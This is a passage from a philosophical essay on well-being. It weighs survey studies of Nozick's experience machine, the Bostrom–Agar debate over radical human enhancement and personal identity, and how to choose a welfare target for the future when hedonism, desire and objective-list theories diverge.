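In *Real People* (1988), a book about personal identity, Kathleen Wilkes objects that philosophers' thought experiments leave out background conditions. A chemist can say what she held constant, but a philosopher who imagines people dividing like amoebas rarely says what else about them would have to be different. The case of Ruth, who wants above all else that a lamp stay lit, has the same problem. We don't know whether she could still hold a conversation or remember her sister fondly, and our verdict may depend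 on whether we imagine that she could.

Scale is hard to imagine too. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people can't feel the difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000, they probably can't feel the difference between ten times the usual pleasure and a thousand times. But a hedonist's claim about an extreme life depends on that difference.

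Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza raise the problem for unusual minds by imagining an artificial being that can split into many copies and later merge again. Rules such as one person, one vote don't make sense for such a being, and the idea of how well a life goes for the person who lives it also becomes hard to apply. If Ruth split into a thousand Ruths for one evening and each enjoyed a different concert, it is not obvious whether she would have had a thousand evenings' worth of pleasure or one.

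Jakob Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011) considers two separate objections to outlandish cases, such as those involving people with spare eyes in their shoulders. One is that moral principles only have to guide action in our world, so it doesn't matter what they imply about such people. The other is that intuitions formed in our world are unreliable elsewhere.

The complaint about relevance is weak here. *Experiment THIS!* quotes Parfit as distinguishing "deeply impossible" cases, which contravene the laws of nature, from cases that are only technically impossible. As far as anyone knows, the tank is only technically impossible, and the argument for divergence assumes that a powerful optimizer could build things like it. A theory used as a welfare target therefore has to be right about strange lives. This does not answer the complaint about reliability.

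### What happens when researchers ask people

Researchers can check how people reach their verdicts, at least about the experience machine. Nozick's thought experiment was very influential. Dan Weijers listed 28 scholars who treated it as a successful refutation, according to Lorenzo Buscicchi's survey of the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers reports surveys of first-year philosophy and marketing students, each of whom read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 preferred reality. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Weijers thought another tenth had imagined things the story didn't contain. Buscicchi considers this count partly unfair, because it includes people who called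 the machine unnatural, which is close to one of Nozick's objections.

Those two groups come to about 29 people. Of the other 50 students, 37, or 74 percent, refused. Even if all 29 would have plugged in had they understood the story, 47 percent of the whole sample would still have refused. So misunderstanding could explain why a large majority refused, but not why nearly half the students did.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education described his experiment, undergraduates read a scenario in which a stranger comes to their door, tells them their whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether they want to be unplugged. One group read nothing about their real life, another read that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third read that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each group had 24 students.

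Weijers wanted a version of the experience machine case in which neither option was the familiar one, so he asked about a stranger named Boris. Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches, and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Respondents had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on family, friends and society.

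Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept the Boris scenario but made the two lives equally happy, and asked 81 people recruited online. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with an "experience pill" that gives pleasure without hiding the real world. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, used new American samples. He told 140 people that the machine offered a far more enjoyable life with enhanced copies of the people they liked. He told another 101 the same and added that all their friends and family had already moved into machines of their own.

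| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine (or pill) |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | Plug in, Nozick's version | 16% |
| | Plug in, reworded to remove distractions | about 32% |
| | Whether a stranger should plug in | about 44% |
| | Whether Boris should choose the machine | 55% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or go to prison | 87% |
| | Stay, or go to a real life not described | 46% |
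| | Stay, or be rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Plug in, short version | 29% |
| | Take the pill | 53% |
| Weijers, online | Plug in | 42% |
| | Plug in after friends and family have | 68% |
| Cosker-Rowland | Whether Boris should choose the machine, equal happiness | 10% |

The second and third figures are sums, from the differences between versions that Weijers reports.

### How much of the refusal is bias

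Status quo bias is an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine because they don't want to abandon the life they know, not because they value reality. In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another influence and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning there.

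His reversed version doesn't remove the bias, though. As Cosker-Rowland points out, it makes the machine the status quo, so any bias now favors the machine. In Nozick's version, 84 percent chose reality, and in the reversed version, 54 percent did when reality was not described. If the bias shifts answers equally in both directions, about 69 percent would choose reality if there were no bias. This is only a rough estimate, because different groups of students answered the two versions, and those in the reversed version had no reason to think that reality would be less pleasant. With 24 people in a group, the 54 percent could also easily be 35 or 70 percent in the wider population.

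Weijers's sequence is more informative. Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and Boris. Rewording the story added about 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and making the stranger's past half real and half simulated added another 12. Only the last step targeted status quo bias alone, although choosing for a stranger probably reduces it as well. On these figures, status quo bias accounts for between a third and three-fifths of the change, and distractions in Nozick's story account for the rest.

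Philosophers also disagree about whether a preference for one's present life is a bias. Basil Smith, a critic of De Brigard, argued that people reasonably want to keep particular things, such as their friends and home. In his own survey of people from two countries and several walks of life, 71 percent wanted to stay in the machine when leaving meant starting again. Weijers (2019) takes the objection seriously in *There's No Place Like Home*. If Ruth refuses the tank because she doesn't want to lose her sister, a desire theorist will say she is right about what is good for her. A hedonist will call her refusal an error unless the loss would make her less happy. So whether this preference is a bias depends partly on which theory of well-being is true, and the surveys can't settle that.

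The online results suggest that much of what people want from reality is other people. Support for the machine rose from 42 to 68 percent when people could no longer keep their friends and family by staying out. This is awkward for an objective-list theorist who says that friendship must be real to be good, because a majority preferred simulated versions of the people they loved to a real world where they would have to make new friends. Weijers concludes that Nozick was wrong about the supreme importance of reality. But the machine also offered far more pleasure and perfect health, so the 68 percent had several possible reasons for choosing it.

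Weijers also found that people who were more interested in virtual reality, or who had felt more depressed in the past week, were more likely to plug in. He warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance. If familiarity does make people more willing, opinion could change as the technology spreads, and we would have to decide whether people had learned something or just got used to it.

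According to Buscicchi, Guido Löhr tested professional philosophers on several versions of Nozick's experience machine and found them only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who preferred reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the others gave answers that ignored or embellished the story. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", though Nozick says that others can plug in too.

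### What the surveys leave standing

The result for Boris doesn't support hedonism, even though 55 percent of the students chose the machine. If only pleasure is good for him, the machine is clearly the better choice, yet 45 percent chose reality. The paper's notes imply that 77 students answered, and with that many, 55 percent is hard to distinguish from an even split. Weijers concludes that his version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only our mental states matter.

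Cosker-Rowland suggests that many respondents hold a mixed view, on which both pleasure and reality are good for us but a large amount of pleasure outweighs reality. That would explain why 87 percent of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison, but only half preferred it to Monaco. It would also explain why 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose the real life when both lives were equally happy, since on a mixed view he would gain reality without losing any pleasure.

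But almost any hedonist with a little doubt would also choose the real life. Even someone 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters should do so, because they give up nothing and the real life might be better. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call this the freebie problem in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. Respondents also could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which Buscicchi thinks severely undermines the survey. Cosker-Rowland replies that respondents had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. This is a reasonable defense, though people may look for reasons to justify an answer they have just given.

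The result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but it provides little evidence of how much. We need to know that weight to judge an extreme life, because optimizing for pleasure would mean giving up reality for a great deal of pleasure.

### Why philosophers still use strange cases

Defenders of strange cases can compare them to laboratory experiments. Galileo's claim that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate is easiest to test in a vacuum, which nobody meets in daily life. Likewise, pleasure and real friendship usually go together, so we have to separate them to find out whether friendship matters in itself. Grundmann (2023), in *Wie man Gedankenexperimente wasserdicht macht* ("How to make thought experiments watertight"), adds that a philosophical theory is a claim about every possible case, so a single possible counterexample refutes it.

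Grundmann admits that Nozick's version of the experience machine has three flaws. Nozick doesn't describe the life a person would have outside the machine, and someone in agony would sensibly plug in. The thought experiment is also about what people would choose, whereas hedonism is about what is good for them, and people may choose against their own good for the sake of others. Finally, readers may not grasp everything that follows from the story. Grundmann thinks a better description can fix all three flaws, much as an experimenter improves her apparatus.

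*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) compares the remaining worries to social scientists' worries about the internal and external validity of experiments. An experiment has internal validity if the thing the researcher changed caused the result, and external validity if the result also holds elsewhere. Cosker-Rowland's version does better than Nozick's on internal validity because it removes the difference in pleasure. It does less well on external validity, since a preference for reality between two equally happy lives may be no evidence about a life with a thousand times the usual pleasure. *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* raises a similar doubt about whether two cases that match in every respect we have identified as relevant must get the same verdict.

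Sometimes an ordinary case can do the same work. Like Nozick with his deceived children, Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman who dies happy although his family and colleagues were only pretending to love and respect him. Most people think he would have been better off if the love had been real, and deceived husbands and wives exist. So the intuition that reality matters to some extent doesn't rest on the tank alone. (Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral disapproval distorts such comparisons too.)

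Distrusting intuitions about strange lives also weakens the case for hedonism. The main argument against objective lists is that knowledge or achievement would be worthless to someone who neither enjoyed nor wanted it, and that is an intuition about a very strange person. A hedonist who tells us to ignore our intuitions about the tank can't then appeal to our intuitions about her. We may know that pleasure is good from feeling it, without having to imagine strange lives, but nearly everyone already accepts that it is good. The hedonist has to show that nothing else is good, and feeling pleasure can't show that.

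Abstract principles don't seem any more reliable. Weijers reports that when he asks people without philosophical training whether an event can affect how well their life goes if they never experience its effects, they answer confidently, but often contradict themselves when he then asks about being insulted behind their back.

Some verdicts stay firm when researchers change the case. Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure and no simulated world. Only 5.3 percent called this a good future that we should want to achieve. This case is closer than Nozick's tank to the universe of euphoric nervous tissue. But a question about everybody's future invites moral judgments as well as ones about well-being, and participants may have pictured boredom or addiction even though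 the story excludes both. The result needs to be repeated with a question about one person's well-being before it counts for much against hedonism.

### What a decision-maker can conclude

Suppose we have to decide whether the tank would be good for Ruth, and that the question has an answer. Hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory fit ordinary lives about equally well, so we start by giving each a one-in-three chance of being true. We know that only hedonism favors the tank, and we also find the tank appalling. How far that reaction should change our view depends on how much more likely we would be to have it if the tank were bad for Ruth than if it were good.

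| How much likelier the reaction is if the tank is bad | Resulting chance that the tank is good for Ruth |
|---|---|
| 9 times | 5% |
| Twice | 20% |
| No likelier | 33% |

If her reaction is reliable, she can reject the tank with some confidence. If it is worthless as evidence, she should be much less sure, but the chance that the tank is good only returns to one in three. Discrediting an objection to the tank isn't evidence that the tank is wonderful. Someone who is 95 percent sure it would be wonderful needs evidence for hedonism that ordinary lives can't provide, because the three theories mostly agree about those lives.

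The one-in-three figures are invented, and a philosopher who finds the arguments for hedonism much stronger will give it a higher starting figure. He may be right, but he should check that those arguments don't rely on intuitions about lives as strange as Ruth's in the tank.

The further a proposed life is from lives that people know, the less confident both its supporters and its critics should be. Nobody has lived Ruth's life without her insomnia, but millions of people sleep well, so we can predict fairly reliably that a cure would do her good. A mood implant that made her as cheerful as the most cheerful people alive would be harder to judge, and permanent euphoria beyond anything people have felt would be harder still.

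## Whether radically enhanced people would be better off

Ruth could move far from ordinary life through a series of small changes. Doctors might cure her insomnia this year, make her memory as good as her quickest pupil's when she is fifty, and make it better than anyone's has ever been when she is sixty. Each change might seem sensible when she made it. This gradual route is easier to imagine than the tank, and philosophers disagree about whether people who took it would be better off.

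Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who favors moderate enhancement and opposes radical enhancement, distinguishes the two by how far they improve our abilities, whether through genes, drugs or implants. Moderate enhancement improves them to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings, and radical enhancement takes them far beyond. According to a review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar's examples of radical enhancement include running a marathon in fifteen minutes and living for a thousand years. A definition of enhancement also has to specify which capacities are worth increasing. If exceeding human norms were enough, John Danaher notes in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), a drug for gaining enormous amounts of weight would count as an enhancement.

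### Bostrom's case for going further

The philosopher Nick Bostrom names three. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, calls a being posthuman if its healthspan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory and reasoning, and also the ability to appreciate music or humor. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and people. He leaves aside cost, risk and the effects on society, and argues roughly as follows:

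1. People already want more of these three capacities and go to great trouble to get them.
2. Those who have a capacity to a high degree are the best judges of whether more is worth having, and they tend to want more.
3. It is implausible that extra capacity is rewarding up to the present human limit and worthless beyond it.
4. A person could gain such capacities while remaining herself and keeping her commitments.
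5. So for most people now alive, there is some posthuman life that it could be good for them to have.

The evidence is best for healthspan. In one survey, only 27 percent of people said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64 percent said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. Bostrom suspects that people try to sound wise about death when they answer the first question, and treat the second more like a real choice. The second question may also have made people picture a healthier old age, which would explain the difference by itself. Bostrom also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41 percent would not give up any time in their current state for a shorter life in excellent health, and another 28 percent would give up at most one month in twelve. So people who are very old value their lives more than the young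 expect, much as people who become paraplegic usually find their lives worth living, although many able-bodied people say they would rather die.

For cognition, Bostrom relies on the impression that gifted people are at least as eager to improve as everyone else. He guesses that if people had to spend the rest of their lives in solitary confinement with books and instruments, the most musical would still practice hardest, even without pay or applause. But he admits that they may have become musical because they always wanted to be, in which case their eagerness would reflect their tastes rather than the value of musicality.

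Emotion is the hardest case because it is not clear what counts as having more of it. Bostrom's best analogy is romantic love, which a child can't understand and many adults value above almost anything. We may be just as unable to understand feelings that our brains cannot produce. He thinks there may be a limit to how much joy humans can feel for long without becoming manic, but that minds built differently might feel far more and still deal sensibly with the world.

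In all three cases, Bostrom extrapolates from people inside the ordinary range to people outside it. He calls the argument defeasible, and adds that posthuman capacities would make many more kinds of life possible, so it would be surprising if our small share already included all the best ones. He compares us to a tribe that has never left its valley. But the number of unexplored kinds of life is as good a reason to expect dreadful lives among them as excellent ones. Bostrom accepts this, and claims only that some posthuman lives would be good.

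### Agar's case for stopping

Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) argues that some things are valuable relative to a species, so experiences that members of one species properly value may lack value for another (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011). Jamie Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) defends the idea by comparing us with chimpanzees. Bostrom expects posthumans to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics, but few of us take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair, even though we are closely related to chimpanzees.

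In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar explains how more of a capacity could be worse for its owner. Chess can bring prize money, which a player could get in other ways, and the experience of planning an attack, which comes only from playing. Alasdair MacIntyre called these external and internal goods. Agar thinks that external goods generally keep growing as a capacity grows, while internal goods grow for a time and then decline. So an extra 100 IQ points might make someone's life better, while an extra 500 might make it worse. Agar uses "the objective ideal" for the view that more capacity is always better, and "the anthropocentric ideal" for the view that its value can eventually decline.

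Agar's examples come from sport and games. In 2008 Haile Gebrselassie ran the Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, and people began arguing about when somebody would break two hours. Suppose runners replaced their hemoglobin with respirocytes, hypothetical microscopic robots that would carry far more oxygen and let them sprint for fifteen minutes or longer. They would need a new race, perhaps of 262 miles, and Agar expects us to care less about it. Likewise, people kept following human chess after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. An amateur can follow Kasparov's thinking by reading his notes, because Kasparov was once a beginner too, but nobody can imagine examining 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did. In *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Danaher defines the relation missing in such cases, veridical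 engagement, as being able to imagine more or less accurately doing the activity oneself.

Danaher objects that this explains what interests us without showing what is good for us. He also finds the superhuman marathon easy to imagine, since he knows what it is like to sprint and to run for a long time. Another difficulty is that Agar's examples are about spectators. Our boredom at watching the 262-mile race would be little evidence that the runners would be bored, and they would have one another for an audience. Agar grants that enhanced people might find their new abilities thrilling.

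Bostrom responds to the worry about lost challenges by saying that a posthuman could find harder ones, and that someone who has learned to love Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. The Notre Dame reviewer adds that computers have already given us intellectual powers that would have astonished anyone in the eighteenth century, without spoiling Descartes's achievements. That comparison is not quite fair to Agar, since a mathematician with a computer still thinks at human speed.

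Agar's position is stronger for particular attachments than for races. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) says there is "nothing objectively inferior" about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee. But he loves his family in a distinctively human way, and readers care about Jane Austen because of what she tells them about human beings. He thinks those values make it imprudent for him to become either a posthuman or a chimpanzee.

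Bostrom could agree with much of this. He describes a Mr. Bloggs whose deepest commitment is to a wife who doesn't want him to become posthuman, and concedes that the change might be bad for him overall. Bostrom thinks such people are special cases, whereas Agar thinks radical enhancement would be imprudent for the vast majority of us. Much of their dispute is therefore about how many people's central attachments would survive the change. Davies (2016) doubts that our values would shift as severely as Agar predicts, but thinks his argument has some force in the case of cognitive enhancement, which could endanger valuable relationships we already have.

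### What would be left to do

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks a related question about a world in which artificial superintelligence has gone well and nobody needs to work. Scott Alexander explains in his Astral Codex Ten review of the book that people in most earlier utopias still have problems but handle them better. In Bostrom's, machines do everything useful better than we can, a condition he calls post-instrumentality. People could also redesign their own minds, so someone who wanted to know chemistry wouldn't need to study it.

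This weakens part of the case for enhancement. If machines will make the discoveries, Ruth doesn't need a brilliant mind to get the cures and the prosperity, and she would want one only for the sake of using it. Agar likewise argues that we can get the external goods without changing ourselves. The two philosophers then disagree about internal goods, which Agar expects to decline and Bostrom expects to grow.

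Bostrom thinks several sources of well-being would survive, including pleasure and the richness of experience, such as perceiving beauty that we are now too dull to notice. People could still do things that are worthwhile in themselves. Daniel Smith, who reviewed *Deep Utopia* on a Times of Israel blog, mentions building sandcastles and watching birds. People could also set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Another source is "social entanglement", a phrase quoted in the Kirkus review of the book. For example, if Ruth's sister wants a birthday letter that Ruth wrote herself, no machine can supply one, however well it writes.

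The golfers' purposes fit awkwardly on the list. If people can redesign their minds, Ruth could give herself a passion for any task, but the strength of that passion alone would not make the task more worthwhile than the lit lamp. Social purposes do better because they depend on what another person wants, though they last only while that person still wants the letter.

Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review, objects that the book is too concerned with satisfying the values of the people now debating utopia. Someone who lived for millions of years would probably come to feel very differently about having a purpose, and some Eastern traditions already discourage attachment to it. That may be right, but it makes enhanced people's lives harder to compare with ours. If they no longer want purpose, we can't find out whether they have outgrown a need or lost something good by asking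 them.

### One enhanced woman, three verdicts

Suppose that Ruth accepts three changes, one at a time. The table shows what each theorist would say.

| Change | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred extra healthy years | Better, if the years are pleasant | Better, if she wants to live on | Better, because she has more time for friends, learning and work |
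| A mind a thousand times faster | Better only if she enjoys it | Worse by her old desires if she loses interest in her sister and her novel, and possibly much better by her new ones | Better for knowledge, uncertain for achievement and friendship |
| Joy deeper than any human has felt | Better, by an amount that nobody can state | Better, if her other desires stay the same and she still fulfills them | Better, if she keeps the other goods |

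The extra years matter a lot to a hedonist who adds up pleasure. If Ruth has forty years left, another hundred of the same quality would multiply her remaining pleasure by 3.5. To match that in forty years, her average day would have to become 3.5 times as pleasant, and nobody is sure what that means. So the largest gain a hedonist can confidently predict comes from a longer life, the least exotic of the three changes.

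Hedonists face a new problem when enhancement promises deeper joy, because it is hard to compare how joy feels before and after. Bostrom suggests that an experience that would consume us might be merely "spicy" to a posthuman mind. If so, a hedonist should count it as merely spicy, since he cares how it feels to the person having it. A brain that can carry a stronger signal doesn't necessarily produce more pleasure. The enhanced Ruth might rate a perfect day a ten, just as she does now, and no third person could compare the two tens by having felt both. If she remembered clearly and accurately how her old days felt, she could make the comparison herself.

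A desire theorist has to choose between the Ruth who wants to finish her novel and the Ruth who finds it childish. None of the rules for changed desires discussed earlier settles that choice when an optimizer controls the change. Agar offers a rule based on where the person is heading. We let the future adult overrule the eight-year-old who wants to get married because adults have better judgment and most children want to grow up. By this rule, people who expect radical cognitive enhancement should likewise defer to their future selves, while people who don't expect it can ignore what an enhanced judge would think of their marriage or their taste in novels.

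The rule is attractive, but it gives too much weight to the expectation of enhancement. If Ruth signs up for enhancement on Monday, her love of Austen loses its authority by Tuesday, and if she cancels on Wednesday, it gets its authority back. The rule also fits poorly with the comparison to childhood. We would think that a child who could refuse to grow up was missing something, whatever he wanted, and an enhanced being could say the same about Ruth. Agar can answer that an ordinary adult, unlike a child, has the capacity to run her own life. That is a reason to let Ruth decide, but she could still decide badly.

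Objective-list theorists have to say whether the goods on their list are good for any mind or only for human ones. Knowledge seems to be good for any mind. Achievement is less clear, because difficulty is relative to ability. If an achievement's value depends on how much it demands of the person, a 262-mile race for runners with artificial red blood cells is worth about as much as a marathon is for us, and enhancement doesn't make their achievement more valuable. If its value depends on its results, a mind that cures ten diseases achieves more than one that cures none, however easy the work. The two measures mostly agree about ordinary people, because their abilities are similar.

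Perfectionists must decide which capacities define a human being. If human beings are essentially rational animals, as Aristotle thought, Bostrom can say that a more rational Ruth fulfills her nature better. If our nature includes growing old or depending on one another, she may be abandoning it. Bostrom considers the objection that it would do a clover no good to become a rhododendron, and replies that a person, unlike a plant, has interests that come partly from what she cares about. This is convincing, but it appeals to what a person cares about, as a desire theorist would, rather than to human nature.

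Vaccari (2019) goes further in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, arguing that Bostrom's case needs a standard of value that holds for both humans and posthumans. According to Vaccari, no such standard is available, so the idea of a better posthuman life has no moral force. Bostrom assumes only that some pairs of lives are comparable. That assumption looks safe for healthspan, because Ruth could value the same things in good health at 120 as in good health at 45. Vaccari's objection is stronger against the claims about new emotions, because the only beings who could apply the standard don't exist.

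### Whether the enhanced woman would still be Ruth

An enhanced life could be better than a person's current life without being better for that person. Bostrom illustrates this with the composer Joseph Haydn and an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. Bloggs may agree that Haydn had a better life, but if becoming Haydn meant losing his own memories, aims and personality, Bloggs would no longer exist to benefit from the change.

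Many philosophers think that a person survives through psychological connections, such as remembering an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier plan. If Ruth kept 80 percent of her connections from one decade to the next, she would have about 3.5 percent of her present ones after 150 years, even though each decade was closely linked to the one before. Walter Glannon has argued on such grounds that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, and Agar thinks ordinary memory isn't suited to sustaining an identity for that long. Bostrom answers that people can have projects lasting centuries and that doctors who could extend life might also improve memory. If Ruth kept 99 percent per decade, she would still have 86 percent after 150 years. The figures are invented, but the answer does depend on the rate of loss, which nobody can yet measure over such periods.

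Bostrom also lists conditions under which a change in cognition or emotion would most clearly preserve identity. The change should be gradual, be freely chosen at each step, and make sense as part of the person's life story. It should add capacities without removing old ones, and leave her with her memories and many of her relationships and basic desires. He adds that growing up changes us just as much, and nobody thinks that is a misfortune.

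That comparison shows that a great change need not be bad, but an infant has hardly anything to lose, while Ruth has a sister and a half-written novel. Agar adds that changing slowly doesn't in itself protect a person, since people want to avoid dementia even if it comes on gradually. Gradual change is safer mainly because a person has the chance to notice that something is going wrong and stop, which a person with dementia often can't do.

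The choice of welfare target affects whether a change of identity matters. An optimizer told to maximize pleasure in the world would count Ruth's replacement by a happier successor as an improvement. If it were told to benefit Ruth instead, it would have to know when her life ended. If she gradually ceased to exist around the age of ninety-five, the joys of the following century would not benefit her.

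### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a difficulty that remains even if Ruth would certainly survive. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach us something we could not have learned in any other way and change what we care about. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted tell you that it is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try it. But they now have vampires' tastes, and you don't know what it would be like for you. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar.

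A rational chooser is supposed to weigh how good each outcome would be by how likely it is. Paul argues that Ruth can't do this because she doesn't know how good being enhanced would feel. Richard Pettigrew replied in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that she can treat this as one more thing she is unsure of. Suppose her present life is worth 60, and she thinks the enhanced life has a 70 percent chance of being worth 90 and a 30 percent chance of being worth 20. Its expected value is 69, so she should accept, even though she doesn't know what a life worth 90 feels like.

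The reply works for parenthood, because millions of people have had children and researchers can ask them how it went. It works less well for the first person to receive a new kind of mind, because that person has nobody to ask. It also assumes that Ruth's 60 and the enhanced Ruth's 90 are on the same scale. If the enhancement changes what she values, perhaps only the new Ruth would give her life a 90. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. This is a sensible question about curiosity, but answering yes would not show that Ruth will be better off.

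Radically enhanced people's own reports are weak evidence of whether they are better off. According to McBain's (2014) *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, Agar calls a change transformative when it alters how someone evaluates many of her own experiences and achievements. He argues that many such changes are rationally irreversible, because the person may no longer be able to see that she made a mistake. His example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's minds. The victims keep their memories but have no love or ambition left, and they sincerely recommend the change to everyone else. The Notre Dame reviewer answers that Romans thought much the same of Christians, and segregationists of civil rights campaigners, so onlookers' feeling that converts have lost their minds is poor evidence that they have.

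### Comparisons that survive

Some comparisons avoid these obstacles because the same standard applies before and after the enhancement. A cure for Ruth's insomnia is the clearest case, and extra healthy years are nearly as clear if she wants them and keeps her memories. On all three theories, she would almost certainly be better off with either. The same is true of a better memory or a keener ear for music if she keeps her old abilities, desires and friendships.

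Comparisons are also fairly trustworthy when Ruth's judgments before and after the enhancement agree. Suppose she wanted a sharper mind, got one, still loves her sister and is glad of the change. A desire theorist then has no conflict to resolve, and a list theorist can check that she still has her friends and her work. If she regretted the change, that would also be evidence, since the enhancement had no tendency to produce regret.

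Comparisons of a person's well-being before and after enhancement fail when enhancement replaces the standard used to judge it. If enhancement led Ruth to invent new art forms and lose interest in everyone she knew, she may still have a splendid life, and a hedonist who trusted her reports could say it was better than her old one. But on a desire theory, the answer depends on whether her old or new desires count. On an objective list theory, it depends on whether human friendship is still good for her or only for beings like her former self.

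Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, treats radical enhancement as a choice between present and future values and makes a case for incremental change. Small steps have an advantage, because at each one Ruth remembers the previous stage well enough to compare the two, and she can go back if the step is reversible. But these comparisons don't show that the whole change is an improvement. Even if she judged each of fifteen steps an improvement by the values she held at the time, the Ruth of forty-five might still reject the final life.

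## Choosing a welfare target when the theories diverge

People may have to set a welfare target for others before anybody knows which theory of well-being is true. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes two ways this could go wrong. People might fill the future with "happiness machines", beings that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. If an objective-list theory is true, that future lacks almost everything of value. Or people might live rich lives full of friendship, learning and art. If hedonism is true, they have wasted resources that could have supported happiness machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that often no option would turn out very well on most reasonable views.

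### Fussy and easygoing views

How bad a mistake is depends on how far other futures fall short of the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure this with gambles. They give the best future humanity could realistically reach a value of 1, and extinction a value of 0. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures is worth more than 0.5 on that view, and fussy if only a narrow range is.

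The essay's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free and peaceful people with a restored natural world. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, describes a choice between keeping this utopia and taking a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. The writers' intuition is to refuse the gamble, though they end up thinking that intuition is mistaken. If extinction is worth zero, refusing only implies that the utopia is more than a tenth as good as the best future. To call it more than half as good, we would also have to refuse a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction.

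Whether a view is fussy depends partly on whether value has an upper limit. A hedonist who simply adds up pleasure sets no limit, so he thinks twice as many equally happy beings are twice as good. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so by his standard an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Settling all of them wouldn't be enough either, because the best use of each galaxy would probably be far better than almost any other use. As evidence, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This evidence is weak, because it isn't clear what "twice as intense" means.

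A view with an upper limit on value can still be fussy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, humanity can add only a small fraction of the total. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off is practically a straight line, so the view is as fussy as one with no limit.

If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how goods and bads combine. Suppose they count separately, each with its own limit, and one solar system of happy people gets us halfway to the upper limit. Then one solar system of misery gets us halfway to the lower limit, and a civilization spread across every reachable star could ruin its future by misusing one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources. If we instead subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, the view is easygoing but has a strange implication. A million galaxies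 of misery and a million galaxies of happiness would cancel out, so adding a single common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly great.

MacAskill has also proposed "saturationism", which limits how much value each kind of life can add. As Cosmos Institute explains it in *Optimization and its Discontents*, further lives of the same kind add less and less value, so the best future contains many different kinds. A universe of identical happiness machines would therefore be a poor one even if each machine had excellent well-being. Cosmos Institute objects that MacAskill and his collaborators calibrated the theory to their own intuitions, so it will tend to give the answers they already favored.

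A single flaw could also ruin a future if the future's value is the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. The best quarter of futures have values above 0.034, and the best 0.1 percent have values above 0.48. By my calculation, only about 1.5 percent of futures would reach even half of 0.48.

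Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of an individual life may be the product of several factors, since chronic pain can spoil a life in which everything else goes well. A hedonist will reject this view because he thinks there is only one factor. But anyone who accepts it has a reason to choose a balanced target, since very high scores on four factors can't make up for a score near zero on a fifth.

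### Backing one theory or averaging all three

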